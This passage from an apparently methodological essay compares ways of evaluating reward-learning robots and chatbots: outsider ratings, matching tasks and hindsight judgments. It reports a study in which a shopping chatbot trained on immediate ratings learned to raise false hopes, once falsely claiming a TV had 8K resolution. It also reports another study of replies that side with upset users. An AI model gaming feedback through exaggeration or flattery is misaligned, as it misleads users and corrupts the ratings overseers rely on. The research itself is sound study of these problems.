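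Transcripts may also leave out some of what matters to users. In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested chatbots that try to calm heated online discussions. Participants played the person who had posted a controversial comment, exchanged a few messages with a chatbot, and rated it. Other participants only read the conversations. Readers and users gave the GPT-4 chatbots similar scores for being fair and specific, but readers gave them significantly lower scores for making the user more cooperative and respectful. Cho and colleagues conclude that users' messages didn't show how much influence the users had felt. It is also possible that users overestimated how much they had changed, and the ratings don't show which explanation is correct.

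Readers scored the weaker chatbots higher than users did, so readers' scores differed less from one chatbot to another. If people who never used the robots also rate them more alike than users do, their ratings will understate an own-reward robot's advantage over a control.

### What a gap can mean

Suppose Ana rates her robot arm a 6 and outsiders rate it a 4. The same 2-point gap could arise in at least four ways. Ana may have got used to the arm bringing the cup close to her face. She may always have liked it close, and the outsiders have different taste. She may know something they don't, such as that reaching farther hurts her shoulder. Or the camera angle may make the cup seem closer to her face than it is.

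The best example of this problem is Shepherd and Rouse (2020), *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*. Seven people walked on a prosthetic foot with adjustable ankle stiffness while prosthetists, the specialists who fit artificial limbs, watched from the side. Each wearer made 39 walks at 13 stiffness levels in random order. After each walk, the wearer and the prosthetists separately indicated whether they would make the foot stiffer or softer.

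On average, prosthetists preferred a foot 26% stiffer than wearers did. The gap was 40 to 50% for two of the wearers and small for two others. One could explain this as accommodation, because the wearers had practiced for about half an hour and might have got used to a soft foot. Shepherd and Rouse suggest other reasons:

- A softer foot may land more gently, which the wearer feels but nobody else can see.
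- Prosthetists may consider too soft a foot more harmful than too stiff a one, and choose accordingly.
- Too soft a foot visibly slaps the ground, while too stiff a foot may be harder to spot. Some wearers also seemed to hide the changes by using their knees differently.

The prosthetists were also much less consistent than the wearers. Once the foot was 5.6% stiffer than a typical wearer liked, the wearer asked for a softer one 84% of the time. Prosthetists reached the same consistency only when the foot was 23% stiffer than they liked. In *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion*, eight wearers could identify a 7.7% change in stiffness with 75% accuracy. This supports the idea that wearers have better information about stiffness, but feeling a difference doesn't prove that they prefer the better stiffness. Shepherd and Rouse say they can't tell whose preference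 was better.

They also asked each wearer to choose a stiffness together with one prosthetist. One wearer, whose choices had been highly consistent when working alone, moved a long way toward the prosthetist's preference and said they trusted the prosthetist's assessment. Researchers who want both opinions should therefore collect the user's before the user hears the expert's.

Ratings from users and outsiders can also differ because the two groups are asked different questions. Lee and colleagues had people correct summaries written by four language models, which could draw on each person's earlier corrections. Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful, at 4.20 out of 5, and changed its summaries the least. They rated TextBabbage 3.40. But outsiders judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the original article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's.

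Outsiders rated the accuracy and relevance of individual summaries, while users rated how much the model helped them over a session. TextBabbage copied longer passages from the articles, which probably made its summaries more accurate without making them easier to edit. TextDavinci's summaries needed fewer corrections as the session went on, and Lee and colleagues suspect it was learning each user's preferences. If so, users had a good reason to like it that outsiders couldn't see, and attributing the difference in ratings to users' accommodation would have counted successful learning as a failure.

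Tracking the gap between the user's ratings and outsiders' ratings over time can narrow the possible explanations. Suppose Ana's rating rises from 4 to 6 over two weeks, while outsiders rate early and late trips the same without knowing which are which. The arm probably didn't visibly improve, so the change is more likely to be in Ana. She may have lowered her standards, or she may have learned that the arm never spills.

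### When everyone approves

If outsiders also give Ana's arm a 6, they may only be responding to how smoothly it moves, and they might like Ben's arm just as much. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders' ratings of many separate qualities reflected one overall impression. So an outsider who rates from 1 to 7 how well an arm matches Ana's wishes may mostly be rating how good it looks.

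Users and outsiders can also overlook the same fault. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice, once in its default style, once as a friend and once as a therapist. The friend replies more often supported the poster's view of what had happened and who was to blame. But 94 lay raters, who had not written the posts, found the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4).

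The lay raters also looked for this siding directly. By majority vote, they caught 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that two clinically trained experts had both marked. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, and the experts agreed only moderately about this behavior. Still, a poster who enjoyed hearing that they were right would probably have approved of the replies too, in which case users and outsiders would agree and both would have missed the siding.

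Confidence can mislead people in a similar way. In another of Lee and colleagues' tasks, 350 people solved crosswords with help from one of four models. Participants rated TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the others on all five puzzles, but its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one and did significantly worse on another. Lee and colleagues suggest that people mistook fluent, confident wrong answers for help. An outsider who read the same chat without the solutions could easily make the same mistake.

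### Matching robots to the people who taught them

Researchers can instead give outsiders a task in which liking the robot doesn't help. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev each teach a robot arm, and all four arms then carry a cup in a kitchen where none of them taught. An outsider watches one arm, looks at all four people's demonstrations, and tries to pick who taught it. Someone who picks at random will be right 25% of the time. So will someone who always picks Ana because her demonstrations look best, since only one of the four arms is hers.

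The outsiders shouldn't know whose arm they are watching or whether it is a fixed-reward control. If they match the control to Ana as often as they match her own arm to her, the software hasn't visibly captured anything about her that the control lacked.

The test only works if people can tell what a robot is trying to do from its movements, and there is some evidence that they can. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers noticed when robots were getting better at a task and described the goals they thought the robots had, although some saw no goal. Matching also doesn't require users to recognize their own behavior, which many drivers in Basu and colleagues' simulator failed to do.

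Say that 40 outsiders take part, ten for each arm, and 20 of them pick the right person. Guessing would produce about 10 correct answers, and would produce 20 or more only about once in 1,700 experiments. So the outsiders can see something of the right person in these arms. But their answers might look like this:

| | Picked Ana | Picked Ben | Picked Carla | Picked Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's arm | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
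| Ben's arm | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla's arm | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Dev's arm | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Here the outsiders can tell that Ana and Ben are careful and that Carla and Dev are in a hurry, and they guess the rest. The software may have learned only one broad trait about each person. Similarly, Chi and colleagues' lay raters identified the style of a reply 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, mainly because they recognized the therapist style.

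To test for finer detail, researchers could use four careful people as the candidates. Chance would still be 25%, but outsiders could no longer identify the right person by carefulness alone. Researchers should also set aside some of each person's demonstrations and ask outsiders to match them to the same person's other demonstrations. If outsiders succeed only 30% of the time, a low score for the arms is weak evidence about the software. The study also needs many more than four teachers, because asking 400 outsiders about the same four arms would make the score for those arms more precise but would still test the software on only four people.

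A score clearly above chance would show that an arm's behavior reflects the right person's demonstrations in ways other people can see. The person getting used to the finished arm can't explain such a score, because the person gave the demonstrations before the arm was finished and the outsiders never saw the person's ratings. The person's belief that the arm learned from them can't explain it either.

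Outsiders could match an arm to the person who demonstrated for it even if the inferred reward were wrong. The arm may have copied the person's habits or mistakes, such as a jerk at the start of each trip, and outsiders may be matching those. People may also want a robot to behave differently from how they move it themselves. And if the arm's fast default setting had already changed a cautious person's demonstrations, outsiders would still easily match the arm to that person.

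For this reason, wishes recorded before anyone has used a robot are a better standard. Each person could describe the trip they want the arm to make, or choose between videos of trips, and people who never used the robot could then try to match the trained arms to those records. If they can match an arm to Ana's demonstrations but not to her earlier wishes, either her preferences changed before or during teaching, or she didn't demonstrate what she wanted.

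When the wishes are choices between trips, researchers can also calculate directly whether the inferred reward predicts them. Outsiders are still useful because they aren't limited to the features the engineer chose. If Ana wrote that she wants quiet at breakfast, an outsider who hears the motor whine will know the arm isn't hers, even if the software measures only speed and clearance.

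## Judgments made later and away from the robot

Outsiders haven't adjusted to Ana's robot arm, but they don't know what she wants. Ana does, so researchers could instead take the robot arm away and ask her about it a month later. Her answer would be a hindsight judgment, a rating that someone gives after the interaction has ended.

By the time Ana makes a later judgment away from the arm, up to three things have changed. Time has passed, and enthusiasm for a new machine fades. The arm and the researchers are out of sight, so she has less reason to be polite, and if she judges a video, she can't make the trip go smoothly by leaning back. She may also have learned how things turned out. For example, a record of the arm's spills would correct a mistaken belief that it never spills.

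In this invented example, six people rate the arm 6 right after using it, each for a different reason. Each of the other columns changes only one thing.

| Reason for the 6 | Beside the arm, right after use | Four weeks later | On video, away from the arm | After learning how often it spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Momentary enthusiasm | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Practiced coordination | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
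| Belief that it never spills | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Lasting change of preference | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Correct reward | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The last two rows are the same, so a hindsight judgment can't distinguish a lasting change of preference from a correct reward. It can only rule out explanations that depend on the moment, the setting or a mistake about the facts.

### Learning how a purchase turned out

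A study of shopping chatbots shows how much knowing the outcome can matter. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot trained on such immediate ratings with one trained on ratings given in hindsight. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the training ratings for both. For the hindsight version, the larger model received a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving its rating.

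The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Ten people used each chatbot in each scenario. Participants saw a list of products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as a TV with 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about that feature and the prices before deciding whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose to keep the product or return it.

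| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if two TVs with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one earns 1 and the other 0.77.

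Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots. Their immediate ratings of the first chatbot did not correlate significantly with true utility. Training on immediate ratings seems to have rewarded raising false hopes. In one test with a simulated customer, a chatbot trained this way claimed that a $1,010 TV had 8K resolution, although its listing gave no resolution.

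The median session lasted under five minutes, so fading enthusiasm can't explain the drop from 3.74 to 2.65. Asking people twice could cause some of a drop like this, but people who used the other chatbot also rated it twice, and their average hardly moved. People who bought nothing could provide a further check, because they learned nothing new between their two ratings.

However, the researchers had assigned the buyers' requirements, so they could tell buyers whether what they got met those requirements. They could tell Ana that her robot arm spilled twice in a hundred trips, but not whether 20 centimeters is the distance she really wants.

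### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues' definitions show what knowledge of the outcome can correct. In simplified form, the value that someone expects right after an interaction is

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s; θ),

and the value with the outcome taken into account is

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s; θ).

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "this TV has 8K", and U is how much the person can expect to benefit from then on, given their preferences θ. The term b(s) is the probability the person assigns to s after the interaction, which a chatbot can change by exaggerating. P(s) is the probability of s under a model of the world that doesn't depend on the chatbot's statements.

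The model that simulates outcomes can make mistakes without encouraging the chatbot to deceive people, because exaggeration doesn't affect the simulated outcomes. In one set of tests with simulated customers, average true utility was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings. It was 0.18 when a large model simulated the outcomes, and still 0.12 when the chatbot's own much smaller model did.

Suppose Ana values a clean trip at 1 and a spill at −30. If she thinks the arm spills once in 1,000 trips, its foresight value is 0.97 per trip. If it actually spills once in 20 trips, its hindsight value is −0.55 per trip.

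Both formulas use the same θ, so if living with the arm has made Ana prefer close trips, her hindsight judgment will reflect the new preference. Her practiced coordination can also still affect the hindsight value, because U depends on what she does next, and she may keep leaning back.

People must also see enough of the consequences. If the benefits at each step count for γ times as much as those at the step before, then judging two systems after N steps misstates the difference between them by at most

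γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. But this result treats θ as fixed, so a longer wait helps with unforeseen consequences and does nothing about a changed preference.

### Good luck and misplaced blame

People tend to judge decisions by how they turned out, so they may rate a robot arm with the wrong reward highly after a lucky month. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, asked 692 people to judge a decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Some read that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. Those who read about a success rated the decision higher, by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations depending on whether the patient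 or the physician had made it. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed the bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports similar results from a survey of over 2,000 people, with average ratings of 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a failure on a scale from −3 to 3.

People also judge machines by outcomes that partly depend on their own actions. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people tried to recognize pictures, received a recommendation from a decision aid, and then gave a final answer. They rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100 after every picture. When their first answer was right and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to a wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one. When the aid gave correct advice, the final outcome made no significant difference to trust.

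So people partly forgave bad advice they had managed to ignore. Accommodation could reduce blame for a robot arm in the same way. If Ana leans back in time, a trip that comes too close does no harm, and she may hardly blame the arm for it.

This could also affect judgments of a robot's intentions. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, analyzed data from 199 people who searched dangerous buildings with a simulated robot. The robot's advice followed a script, so people who worked with the same version had different results only because of their own choices. Those who chose correctly more often rated the robot as more benevolent, by about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale for each additional correct choice out of 24. People rated the robot after each of three missions, so this correlation could also have arisen because a good early impression improved their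 later choices.

A longer record reduces the role of luck. An arm that spills on 5% of trips has a 36% chance of completing 20 trips without a spill, compared with 82% for an arm that spills on 1%, so a clean record over 20 trips barely distinguishes them. Over 200 trips, those chances fall to about 0.004% and 13%. Before asking Ana for a hindsight judgment, researchers could run several hundred trips past a dummy in her chair and show her the results.

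Even with an accurate record, a person may blame the wrong thing for a bad result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people each played six rounds of a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defense. Once a minute, players divided five aircraft between the two tasks. Each round lasted up to seven minutes, and players saw their score at the end. Scores depended more on when players launched defending aircraft than on when they attacked. But after a bad round, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even if they kept the same overall defensive strategy.

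Parakh and Feigh inferred from these changes what players blamed, but players who didn't know what went wrong might also have held back an attack as a sensible precaution. The games also varied in difficulty, so some bad scores may have had little to do with the players' choices. The changes are a problem for a reward learner under either explanation. If Ana overfills a cup, sees it spill on a close trip and lowers her rating of close trips, the software will put more weight on clearance, even though clearance had nothing to do with the spill.

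### What people remember

If Ana rates the arm from memory, some trips may count more than others. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching furniture parts. It succeeded in two, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. People saw the failures at the beginning, middle or end. They rated the robot's competence from 1 to 7 after each video, played a short memory game, and then rated the robot overall.

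| Position of the failures | Average rating after each video | Rating from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Middle | 3.73 | 3.56 |
| End | 3.61 | 2.18 |

Failures at the end lowered the remembered rating by 1.4 points within minutes. Luebbers and colleagues explain this as recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what happened last. However, a robot that starts well and then fails twice may be breaking down, so a lower rating might be reasonable. The final question was also about the robot in general, while the earlier ones were about a single video.

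In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot's early success raised people's trust more than a later one did. Because later events don't always count more, researchers can't apply a standard correction for memory.

Memory can also exaggerate how unpleasant something was. In *How was your day*, Neubauer (2020) found in two studies, with 242 and 175 people, that participants recalled stronger negative feelings at the end of the day than they had reported on average during it. Scharbert (2025) found that the influence of the most intense and final experiences depended on whether people were asked to recall their well-being in general or at specific moments.

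Researchers could therefore have Ana rate individual trips as they happen. A month later, she could rate the same trips after watching them again, instead of from memory. But her later ratings may depend on how the trips are shown to her.

### Kitchen, headset or screen

Most later judgments would use video, and people may want different things from a robot on a screen than from one in the room. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), 31 people compared pairs of routes that a simulated robot took past a person. Each participant chose between the routes in the same 25 pairs in a virtual reality (VR) headset, in an overhead video, and in a video from the person's point of view. Their choices matched for 69.2% of pairs between VR and the overhead video, 68.6% between VR and the first-person video, and 67.0% between the two videos, compared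 with the 50% expected from random choices.

When the choices differed, people using the flat screens tended to favor shorter, straighter routes, which sometimes brought the robot closer to the person. The researchers did not test these differences statistically. They also trained one navigation program on the choices from each interface. The program trained on the VR choices kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 meters from the person, compared with 1.20 meters for the overhead view and 1.28 meters for the first-person video. With only one program per interface, chance in the training could explain some of the difference. Still, a route that Ana finds too close in her kitchen might look acceptable on a laptop.

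The 69% agreement does not tell us how many choices the medium changed, because people might also choose differently if they saw the same pair twice in the same medium. De Heuvel's participants saw each pair only once per interface. Let r be how often a person repeats their choice in the same medium, c how often their choices agree across two media, and q the share of pairs for which the medium changes their usual choice. If people are equally consistent in both media,

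c = r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q, so q = (r − c) / (2r − 1).

With c at 69%, the answer depends heavily on r:

| Agreement when repeated in the same medium | Choices that the medium changed |
|---|---|
| 69% | 0% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 100% | 31% |

So the medium may have changed nearly a third of people's usual choices or none of them. Comparing Ana's choices in the kitchen with her choices on video a month later would have the same problem. Without repeats, researchers might mistake ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the video or for fading accommodation.

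Some robot researchers already include repeats. *FARPLS* (2024) had people compare videos of a robot arm moving objects and included ten pairs to check their consistency. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people each rated 200 duplicate samples of robot navigation. Each person's consistency was "almost perfect" on one question but generally lower on another, so researchers can't use one question's baseline for a different question.

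*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) uses repeated answers to give less weight to inconsistent participants. If a study of accommodation repeated questions before and after practice, this method could mistake a change of mind for unreliability and give those participants less weight. The repeats should come close together, with enough other trips in between that people don't remember their first answer.

### Changing one thing at a time

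To separate the effects of delay, absence and outcome knowledge, researchers could let people practice equally with their own arm and with one that runs another participant's reward. They would then randomly assign each person to one option on each line:

- **Delay:** rate both arms on the last day of practice, or four weeks later with no arm in between.
- **Robot presence:** rate live trips in the kitchen, or recordings from the same chair's point of view in another building.
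- **Outcome knowledge:** first see each arm's spill record from several hundred test trips, or see equally detailed facts that don't matter, such as the weight of its parts.

This gives eight groups. With 20 people in each, 80 people are assigned to each option, so researchers can estimate all three effects from the same 160 participants. If each person's rating of their own arm minus their rating of the other arm has a standard deviation of 1 point across people, the standard error is 0.16 points for each effect and 0.32 points for estimates of how one effect depends on another, such as whether the spill record matters less after four weeks. Each person should give only one set of ratings after practice. Aiyer and colleagues note that in the original operation experiment, where each person judged several versions of a case, some gave matching ratings because they remembered their earlier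 answers.

The presence comparison also changes the medium, so everyone should rate a few trips before the practice period, first on video and then live, with repeats in both. Ana's ratings of her arm's usual trip might have looked like this if she could have given all four:

| | Live | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 4 | 5 |
| After practice | 6 | 5 |

The video rating was a point higher at first because the cup looked farther away on the screen. After practice, only the live rating had risen, so the improvement probably came from coordination or politeness. An extra group could watch the video beside the arm, with the researchers present, to help distinguish coordination from politeness. If the video rating had also risen by two points, Ana would have changed in a way that didn't depend on being with the arm. She might have learned something about it, or her preference might have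 changed.

As with the hearing aids, repeated comparisons before and after use can show whether Ana's preference changed. Suppose that before she met the arm, she chose a trip in which it passed at 50 centimeters over one in which it passed at 20 in nine out of ten blind video comparisons. Four weeks after the arm has gone, and after seeing its spill record, she chooses the 20-centimeter pass in nine out of ten of the same comparisons. Inconsistency, the medium, politeness and momentary enthusiasm are then unlikely to explain the change. An arm that passes at 20 centimeters now suits her, but it learned the wrong reward according to her first ranking.
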